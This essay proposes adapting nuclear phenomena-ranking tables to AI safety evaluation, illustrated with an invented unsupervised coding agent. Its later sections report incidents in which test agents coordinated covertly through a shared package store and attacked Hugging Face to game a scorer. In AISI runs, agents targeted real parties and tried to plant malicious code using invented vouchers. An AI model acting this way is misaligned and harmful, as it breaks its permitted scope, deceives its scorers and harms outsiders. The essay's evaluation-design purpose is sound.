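# Designing a Phenomena Ranking Exercise for Frontier AI Safety Evaluation

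## What a phenomena ranking exercise is, and why it might suit AI evaluation

A phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT, is a tool from nuclear safety. A panel of experts takes one possible accident, lists whatever could affect its severity, and ranks each item both by how much it matters and by how well it is understood. The name refers to both the exercise and the table it produces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sponsors some of these exercises. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes their purpose as guiding research or developing regulatory requirements. The method dates from the 1980s and is still in use. A 2019 exercise on fuel rods with a chromium coating informed the agency's interim guidance on such rods, and another, on how fuel breaks up and scatters after heavy use, ended in March 2024.

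People who test the most capable AI systems can similarly think of far more tests than they can run, and afterwards they have to defend the ones they picked.

### More processes than anyone can study

The standard example is a loss-of-coolant accident. A pipe breaks, the water that cools the reactor core escapes, and the fuel rods heat up. Each rod is a metal tube, called the cladding, packed with uranium pellets. As the cladding gets hotter it can balloon, burst and oxidise, and when emergency water reaches it, it may shatter. Its temperature depends on the mixture of steam and water flowing past, the heat stored in the pellets, the pressure of the gas inside the rod, the grids that hold the rods apart, and dozens of other things. Engineers predict the result with large computer codes, which need a model of each process supported by experiments.

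Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) argued in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* that experts should rank processes first and spend their effort on the ones that matter, because nobody has the resources to quantify the uncertainty of every process and some influence the plant more than others. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues applied the idea to a reactor at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, and found that about 27% of the plausible phenomena were dominant. That figure rests on the experts' own rankings, so it shows how far they were willing to narrow the work but doesn't establish that the other 73% could do no harm.

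Phenomena ranking grew out of a change in nuclear regulation. Since 1974, reactor operators had used deliberately pessimistic calculations to show that their emergency cooling would work. Later research showed how pessimistic these calculations were. In one early study that Boyack and colleagues summarise, removing selected assumptions one at a time lowered a calculated peak cladding temperature by about 700°F. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC explained that the old methods were conservative but inaccurate, and that they needlessly restricted some reactors and raised the cost of electricity. Its September 1988 rule also allowed "best-estimate" (realistic) calculations, provided the operator quantified their uncertainty and accounted for it when comparing the result with the legal limits. To show that this was feasible, the NRC and its contractors developed a fourteen-step method, whose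 third step was to identify and rank the processes. Operators were free to use another method.

### The nine steps

Ranking later became a procedure in its own right. Brent Boyack, lead author of the 1988 overview, facilitated a panel of 22 experts whose work appeared in 2001 as the NRC's *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (NUREG/CR-6744). The panel studied fuel that had stayed in the reactor longer than the old experiments covered. In the 1970s engineers had expected to extrapolate from existing data, but by the mid-1980s they were seeing unexpected changes inside the pellets and faster corrosion of the cladding, and extrapolation no longer looked safe. The panel's report describes the ranking procedure in nine steps.

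1. Define the issue. Here it was whether limits on fuel damage, and the models behind them, still held for heavily used fuel.
2. Set the objectives, including what the panel will hand over at the end. The sponsor usually does this. The NRC wanted a table to guide its later experiments and modelling.
3. Fix the scenario, meaning one design and one course of events. Earlier panels had found that considering several at once held them up. This panel ranked for one type of reactor, the pressurised-water type, and only then asked which ranks would change for the other main type.
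4. Choose the evaluation criterion, or figure of merit: the one outcome against which the panel judges importance. The panel chose fragmentation of the cladding, since a core whose cladding has collapsed may be impossible to cool.
5. Gather the existing evidence, from experiments and from calculations, and have every member study it.
6. List all plausible phenomena and define each one precisely. Completeness is the aim at this stage.
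7. Rank the importance of each phenomenon as high, medium or low, with written reasons. Members of this panel voted only where they had a firm opinion.
8. Rate the state of knowledge separately. "Known" stood for roughly 75 to 100% of full understanding, "partially known" for 25 to 75%, and "unknown" for anything less.
9. Document the definitions, the ranks and the reasons, so that a knowledgeable outsider can follow both what the panel did and what it concluded.

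A panel may go back to any step. Step 8 was a recent addition that corrected a problem with earlier panels, whose members had tended to give a phenomenon high importance when they understood it poorly. A single score therefore mixed importance with how well the phenomenon was understood, and the two call for different responses. An important process that everyone understands needs careful control, but another experiment on it would add little knowledge.

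### Reading one row

One row from the 2001 tables, for the pressure of the gas inside a fuel rod at the start of the accident, looks like this:

| Phenomenon | Importance votes (high / medium / low) | Importance ratio | Would the rank change for other fuel / cladding / reactor / longer use? | Knowledge votes (known / partial / unknown) | Knowledge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure | 7 / 0 / 0 | 100 | No / No / No / No | 0 / 7 / 0 | 50 |

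All seven members who voted on this row ranked gas pressure high, because it sets the starting conditions for how the rod responds and can affect how heat passes through it. They expected the same rank to hold for other fuels, other cladding, other reactors and fuel used for even longer. PIRT users call this judgement extended applicability. All seven also thought that engineers only partly understood gas pressure. The two ratios turn the votes into scores from 0 to 100. The NRC panel flagged a phenomenon for further attention when its importance ratio was above 75 and its knowledge ratio was below 75, so it flagged gas pressure. The panel admitted that the cutoffs were arbitrary and told readers to look also at phenomena that narrowly missed them.

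A flag depends on both scores, as two neighbouring rows show. The panel voted the size of the gap between pellet and cladding highly important but well known, and existing oxidation of the cladding only partly known but of low importance, so it flagged neither. Of the eighteen starting conditions in this part of the table, only gas pressure and the free volume inside the rod met both criteria. The same panel did flag cladding oxidation in a separate table, for calculations of how a single rod behaves, because there it was judging the oxidation's effect on a different calculation. A rank should therefore not be used outside the table it came from.

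### What an AI evaluator has to choose between

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what it does with safeguards in place. Suppose a company leaves a coding agent to fix software bugs overnight, with nobody watching. The agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An evaluator could test whether the agent can get out of its assigned folder. In a second test, the evaluator could leave an administrator's password in a file and record whether the agent uses it to finish the job. In a third, the evaluator could switch on the company's permission checks and count the forbidden actions that still get through. A good result on any one of these tests is weak evidence about the others.

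Developers evaluate their own models, usually before release. Universities, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent organisations such as METR also run evaluations. Outsiders often have restricted access. They may be able to send the model requests and read its replies but not inspect its internal workings or the scaffold that customers will use, and they may have little time before launch. The number of possible tests also grows quickly. To use invented numbers, suppose the evaluators of the overnight agent want to examine 20 behaviours under four sets of permissions and three versions of the scaffold. Running each of the 240 combinations 50 times, at two hours a run, would take 24,000 hours of agent time.

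Some current testing adds little. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a statistical technique from psychological and educational testing to eight safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) and 192 language models. The technique estimates how much each question reveals about whoever answers it. They write that benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. For several of the eight, about ten well-chosen items were enough, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%. Evaluators could spend the savings elsewhere. But the technique only works on existing questions, so if no benchmark covers the password in the file, analysing benchmark scores will not reveal the gap. A panel that starts from the scenario has a chance of noticing it.

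The choice of tests matters most when a developer has to use the results to argue that a system is safe. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. It sets out step by step why the risks of using the system for one particular purpose are acceptable, and gives evidence for each step. For the overnight agent, the top claim might be that unauthorised actions, meaning actions on systems or resources the agent had no permission to touch, will be acceptably rare. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the agent seldom attempts these actions and that the permission checks stop most of the attempts. Each narrower claim needs a relevant evaluation with a stated uncertainty. It also needs some reason to believe that behaviour in the test will carry over to the company's real systems, which is doubtful if the model can recognise that it is probably being tested. The case as a whole also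 needs an account of what nobody tested and why that is tolerable. A long list of passed tests doesn't provide this account, so a sceptical reviewer can still ask why the developer ran those tests and not others.

### The proposal

Expert ranking could supply part of the answer. Before anyone settles the test plan, a panel would choose one scenario for one AI system, list the phenomena that could change the outcome, and rank each by how important it is and how well it is understood. Important but poorly understood phenomena would get priority for testing. For those the panel considers important but well understood, the safety case could cite existing evidence and focus on explaining how they will be kept under control. For the rest, it could cite the panel's written reasons for setting them aside. Those reasons would give the reviewer specific claims to dispute, though they would not show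 that the system is safe.

Nuclear ranking exercises already apply the word "phenomenon" to more than physics. The 2001 panel used it for processes, conditions and properties, and the NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise* ranked the operating states and types of outage of plants at low power or shut down. In AI evaluation, the word can cover any behaviour, capability, process or condition that could change the outcome. For the overnight agent, that would include both reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend, and a badly configured permission file.

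Nobody seems to have published such a table for an AI system. Limited searches of preprints and the web up to October 2026 found none, though a developer may have done the exercise privately. Among related work, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows a different nuclear method, which traces chains of events and estimates how likely they are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses structured questioning of experts, as a PIRT does, but to build a quantitative model of risk. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 broad risks, including cyberattacks and inequality, and gave every one more than a 5% likelihood of catastrophic harm, even assuming pragmatic mitigations. Ratings of such broad risks may help a government decide which to focus on, but they give little help to someone choosing between two tests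 of a coding agent.

Applying a ranking method from the nuclear industry to AI systems in general is different from studying AI for use in that industry, though the two are easy to confuse. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, reviewed for the NRC how AI and machine learning could help operate nuclear plants. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it offers a structured framework for evaluating language models, but it focuses on models that the nuclear industry might use.

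Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI governance and reports the usual objections to the comparison: AI has uses everywhere, people disagree about its risks, and it develops fast and unpredictably. She replies that the comparison can provide concepts and warnings even if the two fields aren't closely alike. This supports borrowing nuclear concepts more than it supports borrowing a nuclear procedure. A ranking is useful only if the panel knows something about what drives the outcome, and AI panels would have no equivalent of the tested computer codes that reactor panels could consult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, and safety practices that fit badly with established risk management. The poor fit is a reason to try an established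 method, though the lack of consensus is a reason to expect split votes and many low knowledge scores.

Another doubt is that it makes no sense to convene a panel of experts to debate what a quick test would settle. A reactor experiment can take years and a great deal of money, but an evaluator can run a simple test of a language model in an afternoon. The case for a panel is stronger when tests are expensive or hard to repeat, such as those that require long unattended runs, realistic copies of a company's systems, comparisons with skilled human workers, or access that a developer will grant only once.

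## Defining the scenario and the figure of merit

A panel can't judge how important a phenomenon is until it knows which outcome the phenomenon might change, and in which system. Suppose the overnight coding agent can reach the internet only through a filter. Using invented numbers, suppose it attempts one forbidden connection on 4% of nights and the filter lets 5% of those attempts through, so the agent succeeds on 0.2% of nights. If the filter were badly configured and let half the attempts through, the agent would succeed on 2% of nights, but the attempt rate would still be 4%. The panel would therefore rank the quality of the filter near the top of its table if it judged importance by successes, and near the bottom if it judged by attempts. If the agent had no internet connection, the panel could leave filter quality out of the table under either measure.

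### How reactor panels fix the scenario

The NRC's 2001 panel on loss-of-coolant accidents also started from the premise that whether a phenomenon occurs, and how much it matters, depends on the plant and the course of events. For the largest break, the panel's briefing assumed that one of the pipes returning water to the reactor had snapped between the pump and the vessel, that the plant had lost outside power, and that the emergency cooling had suffered its worst single failure.

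The briefing then divided the accident into phases. During "blowdown", the first 30 seconds, water bursts out of the break, the chain reaction stops and much of the emergency water escapes too. During "refill", which lasts about ten seconds, water collects below the core while the fuel heats up with almost no cooling, and some rods swell and burst. During "reflood", from about 40 to 200 seconds, water rises through the core and eventually cools the cladding.

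Dividing the scenario into phases keeps the work manageable, because the panel only has to consider what matters in each phase. In their exercise on the Savannah River reactor, Hanson and colleagues made one table for roughly the first two seconds, when coolant flow might become unstable, and another for the period when emergency water enters. Pump performance scored 5 on a nine-point scale in the first table and 7 in the second. The team also used a different safety criterion for each phase, so the phase alone may not explain the difference in scores.

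The 2001 panel left boiling-water reactors, the other main type, until after its baseline ranking. Members who pictured different reactors would have been voting on different accidents. The panel's briefing gave high-end estimates of peak cladding temperature of about 1975°F for the pressurised-water reactor, 1200 to 1300°F for one boiling-water model, and about 1700°F for an older boiling-water model whose core cannot be reflooded. In the older model, oxidation might reach its limit before temperature did.

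### Broken cladding and an abandoned control room

The 2001 panel took its figure of merit, fragmentation of the cladding, from the traditional approach to reactor licensing. Fragmentation is a yes-or-no outcome, which makes it hard to use for ranking when most phenomena change the result only slightly. The panel therefore assessed fragmentation using two quantities that computer codes can calculate, the peak temperature of the cladding and the amount of it that oxidises. American regulations limit these to 2200°F and 17% of the cladding's thickness. For whole-plant calculations, the panel ranked a phenomenon high if the calculated result, such as peak temperature, was sensitive to it.

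A later exercise used a figure of merit that depended on people. In the NRC's *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise* (2008), seven fire scientists considered several fire scenarios at nuclear plants. For each, the organisers supplied room dimensions, ventilation details, photographs of similar rooms and a figure of merit. In one scenario, a fire began in an electrical cabinet in the main control room, and the figure of merit was the time until operators had to abandon the room and run the plant from a backup location.

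The organisers left the panel to work out what would force the operators to leave. Members asked whether operators would go at the first sign of fire or stay until they could no longer survive there. The organisers replied that leaving was a last resort and that the operators had breathing apparatus. Even so, the measure added human behaviour to the table. Most members ranked firefighting by hand as highly important, and three of the six who took part gave the same rank to how people notice a fire. How people notice a fire ranked lower in the other scenarios because only the control room was always occupied. Most members also ranked acid gases high, because the gases could damage electrical equipment and the panel counted equipment failure as a reason to leave. If the panel had defined abandonment by heat and smoke alone, acid gases might well have ranked lower.

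### What an AI scenario must fix

Small changes to an AI system's setup can alter its behaviour as much as changes to piping can alter a physical system's. For example, a model that is harmless with a text editor may be dangerous with a command line and a stored password. A panel would therefore need to settle at least the items below before listing any phenomena. The right-hand column describes the invented scenario for the overnight agent.

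| What to fix | The overnight agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model version | One release, with fixed settings |
| Scaffold | One release; its memory lasts for a single run |
| Tools | Command line, code editor, package installer, web browser |
| Permissions | Change files in one code repository; read and download from listed websites; nothing else |
| Safeguards | A filter that blocks unlisted websites, automatic checks on commands, and logs that nobody reads until morning |
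| Users | One engineer, with no harmful intent, who writes the instructions and goes home |
| Task | A list of bugs, at least one of which involves an outside service that the agent may not use |
| Duration | Up to 24 hours |
| Parallel agents | One, which cannot start other agents or send them messages |

The bug that involves an outside service corresponds to the broken pipe in a reactor scenario. Reactor panels assume that the accident has begun and leave its likelihood to another analysis. This scenario likewise assumes a night on which the agent faces a temptation to overstep, so any probability the panel discusses applies only to such nights. To estimate the risk over all nights, the company would also need to know how often such bugs occur and what happens on ordinary nights.

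The filter and the permissions deliberately don't match. The filter controls which websites the agent can reach but not what it does there, so the agent could upload something to a site where it is only permitted to download. Real configurations can have gaps like this, and a panel that worked from a vague description, such as "restricted internet access", would probably miss them.

### Four tests for the measure

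The nuclear cases suggest four tests for an AI figure of merit. Someone must be able to observe it, at least in a realistic trial. It must be a single quantity, because a phenomenon may raise one quantity and lower another. It should bear on a decision, such as whether to release a model or leave an agent running overnight. And panel members must all interpret it the same way, which the NRC's 2001 panel called extremely important. An easy way to check this is to give the members a dozen borderline cases before the vote and have each decide separately which ones count.

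The probability that an agent completes an unauthorised action works fairly well as a figure of merit. Evaluators can build copies of outside systems and record what the agent does to them, though they will need many runs if the outcome is rare. The company can set a rate above which it won't let the agent run unsupervised. The measure is a single number, but only because it counts a stray upload and a serious break-in as one event each. The word "unauthorised" needs the most careful definition. If the agent posts a question on a public forum and its instructions don't mention forums, members could disagree at length about whether the post was unauthorised. A rule that everything outside the written permissions is unauthorised would resolve this, but it would also count some harmless acts.

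For a model that strangers might misuse, a panel could instead choose how much the model raises a malicious user's chance of success. If 2% of such users would succeed without the model and 5% with it (again invented figures), the gain is 3 percentage points, or a 2.5-fold increase, so the panel has to say whether it means the difference or the ratio. It also has to define "without the model". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If the 2023 models already helped attackers somewhat, the same new model would show a smaller gain against the second baseline than against the first.

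Added success is also hard to observe, since no evaluator can carry out the real attack. As a stand-in, Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, and they warn that these results don't directly estimate success in real crime. The measure can miss harm, too. In their model, the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm per success:

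$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it. An AI system that tripled the number of attempts but left their success rate unchanged would triple the expected harm, yet score zero on added success. Expected harm captures both effects, but the numbers behind it are poorly supported. The authors take worldwide cybercrime to cost about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of their other values are illustrative assumptions. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to set a figure. A panel would do better to use added success for one kind of user and one task, and to state separately that this measure leaves out the number of attempts.

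Developers' safety frameworks offer a third kind of candidate, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger precautions. These thresholds are strongest on the decision test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the July 2026 version, crossing a threshold calls for a strong argument that catastrophic harm remains unlikely, though Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

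They do worse on the other tests. A model can meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues quote from its April 2025 framework, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A phenomenon might affect one and not the other, and two panel members could easily disagree about what "reasonably hardened" means. The Anthropic threshold closest to the overnight agent covers systems that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely, an effect no evaluator could observe in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

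Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) evaluated the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only published commitments, so some companies may have more precise definitions internally.

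A threshold is also a yes-or-no measure. If a model is far above or below it, no single phenomenon will change the result, so all of them will look unimportant. The 2001 panel avoided the same problem by using temperature and oxidation to examine fragmentation. For the first half of OpenAI's "High" threshold, an AI panel could similarly rank phenomena by their effect on the share of runs in which a model takes over a specified test network without human help. The panel would vote using this narrower measure, while the threshold would explain why the exercise was worth doing.

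### The overnight run

For the coding agent, the figure of merit is the probability that the agent completes at least one unauthorised action on an outside system during a run. An outside system is any computer or service that the company does not operate. An action is complete when the outside system accepts it. For example, if the agent finds a password in the repository and uses it to upload a corrected software package to a public site from which it is only authorised to download, that counts, even if the correction is helpful. An upload that the safeguards block doesn't count, and neither does deleting the company's own files.

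"Per run" matters because companies may run many agents. At a hypothetical rate of one event in 1,000 runs, a company that ran one agent on such a task every night would have about a 31% chance of at least one event in a year. With twenty independent agents a night, it should expect about seven events a year. Agents that exchange information aren't independent, so a group of them would need a separate scenario.

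A reactor accident passes through its phases in a predictable order within minutes, but an agent might hit its first serious obstacle after ten minutes or after twenty hours. Events therefore mark the start and end of an agent's phases better than elapsed time does.

1. **Start-up** runs from launch until the agent's first change to the code. The agent reads its instructions, the list of bugs and the files, including any passwords that someone has left in them.
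2. **Routine work** consists of editing, testing and downloading within the permissions.
3. **Obstruction** begins when the permitted methods fail, for example because a bug can't be fixed without the forbidden service. The agent may look for a way round, turn to another bug or stop.
4. **Attempt** begins with the first step of an unauthorised action on an outside system and ends when the action succeeds or fails.
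5. **Shutdown** begins when the agent finishes its list or reaches 24 hours. The run is over only when every process the agent started has stopped, since an upload it scheduled earlier could still go out.

The agent may alternate between routine work and obstruction many times. It may also go straight from routine work to an attempt if it mistakes somebody else's server for the company's. The panel would rank each phase separately, as in the Savannah River exercise. The factors that make the agent look for a way around a bug matter mainly during obstruction, while the filter and the command checks matter most during an attempt.

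### Choosing without an agreed limit

Reactor panels could refer to legal limits such as 2200°F. There is no agreed equivalent for how often a company's agent may interfere with a stranger's computer, so an AI panel or its sponsor has to choose what to measure, and that choice is partly a value judgement. The measure for the coding agent counts harm to outsiders but not losses to the company itself, and it gives a nuisance the same weight as a disaster. Someone with different priorities could reasonably choose another measure and get a different ranking.

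This objection is fair, but the nuclear limits were less settled than it suggests. By the 1990s, corrosion during normal operation could use up as much as 14% of the cladding's thickness. As an interim measure, the NRC counted this corrosion towards the 17% limit, which left little room for oxidation during an accident.

Hanson and colleagues considered four criteria for the first seconds of their accident, and the available data influenced their choice as well as the danger. Keeping the core in a shape that water could cool would have restricted the reactor's power least, but they doubted that experiments could support an estimate of its uncertainty. The start of boiling at the fuel's surface had ample data but was far too strict. They chose the appearance of significant steam pockets in the coolant, while accepting that this too might be stricter than necessary.

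A panel can also rank phenomena by their effect on the probability of an unauthorised action before anyone agrees what probability is tolerable. The company must decide that by the time it acts on the results. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find it hard to scrutinise. A written figure of merit, with reasons and the names of those who chose it, at least gives critics something definite to contest. The people whom the agent might harm should have a say in choosing it, since expertise in language models gives panel members no special authority over whose losses count.

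If people disagree about which outcome matters, the panel can rank the phenomena in a separate table for each outcome. The NRC's fire panel did this for a burning pool of 53,000 litres of oil in a turbine building. In one table, the figure of merit was damage to equipment in the neighbouring control room, which the fire could affect through a hole in the wall. In another, it was the collapse of the building's steel frame.

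For the coding agent, a second table could use the probability that a run destroys company data that nobody can restore. Backups would rank high in that table and very low in the table for outside systems, while the internet filter would probably do the reverse. Averaging the two tables would make both safeguards look moderately important, which is wrong in each case. However, separate tables take more of the panel's time, and somebody still has to decide which one gets the testing budget first.

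## Listing the phenomena

Once the scenario and the figure of merit are settled, the panel can list anything that might raise or lower the probability that the overnight agent completes an unauthorised action. The panel should include phenomena that may not matter, because ranking one low takes only a few minutes, whereas a phenomenon that nobody lists gets no votes and probably no test. The NRC's 2001 panel on loss-of-coolant accidents, for example, had 64 entries in its table for calculating how a single fuel rod behaves.

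### What can go on the list

The 2001 panel used the word "phenomenon" broadly because it also wanted to consider how people would use the table in computer codes and experiments. It counted processes such as the rewetting of hot cladding, conditions such as the gas pressure in a rod before the accident, and properties such as the amount of hydrogen the metal can dissolve. Its tables on experiments also listed features of the tests themselves, such as whether the tested tube contained fuel.

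An AI panel needs the same freedom, because a filter that lets uploads through or a log that nobody reads until morning could determine whether an attempt succeeds. The company can also probably fix a filter sooner than it can retrain a model. An entry such as "the company loses its customers' trust" still doesn't belong on the list, because it would happen after the unauthorised action and couldn't affect its probability.

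Each entry also needs a written definition. The 2001 panel struggled to agree on what terms meant, partly because the panel was so large. When members rated the state of knowledge, they sometimes rated how well a quantity was known and sometimes how well its effect on the accident was known. These ratings could differ, because engineers can measure a quantity precisely without knowing its effect.

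The same thing could easily happen with reward hacking. One member might picture an agent that deletes a failing test from the company's own code, which touches no outside system. Another might picture an agent that breaks into a server to find the grading criteria for its work. They would vote differently on importance even if they agreed about how the agent behaves. A good definition states what the entry covers, what it leaves out, and what an observer would need to see to conclude that it had happened.

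### Three ways to find entries

The 2001 panel modelled its categories and definitions on a table it had already made for a different accident. An AI panel has no earlier table to copy, but it can borrow from methods engineers use to search for hazards.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every part works as designed. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI and applies it to three systems from medicine and creative work, including a model for predicting sepsis in premature babies and an image generator. The analyst first identifies the losses people want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, and draws a boundary around what the developers can control. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For each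 control action, the analyst asks when taking it, failing to take it or mistiming it would be unsafe, and then looks for what could cause each unsafe case. The result is a list of safety requirements.

In the overnight scenario, the engineer controls the agent through instructions, and the agent acts on the repository and on websites through commands. One unsafe action would be uploading to a site where the agent is only allowed to download. STPA yields three possible explanations: the agent may be wrong about its permissions, the filter may fail to block the upload, and the engineer may be unable to step in because the log arrives too late. Each explanation gives the panel an entry, and the last two concern something other than the model.

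Probabilistic risk assessment starts from the system's features. The version in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses a description of the system, test results and expert judgement to produce a report card, which estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands and gives reasons for the estimates. To find hazards, the assessor goes through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, and traces how each could lead to harm. The overnight agent's ability to find security flaws suggests an entry for cyber skill, and its web browser suggests another for pages that contain instructions meant to mislead it. At this stage the panel needs only these pathways, not the likelihoods, which for a new agent would be little better than guesses.

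Failure mode and effects analysis is older, with military uses going back to the 1940s. It starts with a list of parts or steps. For a machine-learning pipeline, the steps run from collecting data through training and testing to deployment and monitoring. The team asks how each part or step could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how anyone would notice. They record the failures in a table, usually with scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. At one step in the overnight agent's operation, the scaffold shortens the record of a long run so that the model can still read it. If the shortened version omits a rule, the agent may break that rule even if nothing else fails.

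Rismani and colleagues object that studying components separately misses harms that arise when they interact. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adds that a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known functions, and that an AI system may fail in ways no one has diagrammed. These are good reasons to use failure mode analysis for the software and procedures around the model, and the other two methods for the rest. But all three methods depend on what analysts can imagine an agent doing, so the panel should also read about agents' actual behavior.

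### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program by using one specified flaw. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

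OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to join the attack. OpenAI had replaced the store after earlier agents overloaded it, but the replacement still did not keep the agents' activity separate. Two days after the replacement, the agents set up their main message board.

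ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check their methods. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

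The incident gives a panel reason to list reward hacking, persistence, coordination between agents, cyber skill and faults in the agents' isolation. It is much weaker evidence of how often to expect them. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, and their brief did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on two simulated networks. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious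 code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this would be a poor estimate for the overnight agent because its developer's filters would presumably be on. The 19 actions also were not independent. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of them, mostly in a single sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones.

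AISI's account of the causes is more useful to a panel than its count. The task was hard, and the agents kept looking for a way to complete it. In some runs, faulty prompts led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring not designed for watching evaluations. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing.

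### The list for the overnight agent

The table below draws on all these sources. A real exercise would probably produce several dozen entries, but ten are enough to show how the method works.

| Phenomenon | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Misread authorisation | The agent treats a forbidden action as permitted | Breaking a rule that it has correctly identified |
| Reward hacking | The agent gets a bug marked as fixed by a route the engineer did not intend | Honest fixes that don't work |
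| Persistence after a blocked attempt | After an error or a safeguard stops it, the agent looks for another way to the same result | Moving on to another bug |
| Evaluation awareness | The agent judges, rightly or wrongly, that it is probably in a test | A plain statement by the engineer that the run is a test |
| Loss of instructions over long runs | A rule from the start of the run stops affecting what the agent does | Rules that were unclear from the start |
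| Instructions planted in retrieved content | Text in a web page, package or file gets the agent to do something the engineer did not ask for | Messages from agents at work at the same time |
| Coordination among parallel agents | The agent exchanges information, tasks or access with other agents at work at the same time | Material left by agents that have finished |
| Cyber skill | How well the agent can find and use security weaknesses when it tries | Whether it tries |
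| Sandbox misconfiguration | The agent's sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, allows something its written permissions forbid | Barriers that work as intended but that the agent defeats |
| Gaps or delay in monitoring | Nobody who could stop the run learns of an attempt before the action is complete | Warnings that someone sees and ignores |

Not every entry describes a fault. Much of a coding agent's usefulness comes from its persistence, which becomes dangerous only when the remaining ways forward are forbidden. A sandbox can also be "misconfigured" by choice. For example, a company may knowingly allow uploads to a site because blocking them would also break downloads.

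Coordination belongs on the list even though the scenario has only one agent and it can't send messages to others. Agents belonging to other people may visit the same public websites, and one of the agents in AISI's study left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. The panel might well rank coordination low for a single agent and record that the rank would change for a company that runs twenty agents.

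### Capability and tendency

The list has separate entries for cyber skill, persistence and reward hacking, rather than a simpler single entry called "hacking", because an agent's ability to do something and its tendency to do it can change separately. In the earlier invented example, the agent tried on 4% of nights and succeeded in 5% of its attempts, so it succeeded on 0.2% of nights. If a new version tries equally often but is skilled enough to succeed in 20% of its attempts, that figure rises to 0.8%. If the company instead trains the old version to try on only 1% of nights, it falls to 0.05%.

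Ability and tendency also need different tests. To measure ability, an evaluator asks the agent to break into a copy of a system and gives it permission. A test of tendency gives the agent an ordinary task with an opportunity to overstep, without suggesting that it do so. AISI set out to measure ability and found evidence of tendency by accident. Ability may also affect tendency, because a more able agent may notice more openings and so make more attempts. The panel can note this link beside both entries and leave its size to be measured later.

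### Behaviour and mechanism

Misread authorisation is awkward to define because it depends on what the agent thought it was allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues could look for this in the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. The agents acknowledged there that the attack was out of scope, so the table's definition excludes this case. AISI's case is harder to classify because the agents had no explicit prohibition to misread, and AISI can't yet say how far they took the whole situation to be fictional.

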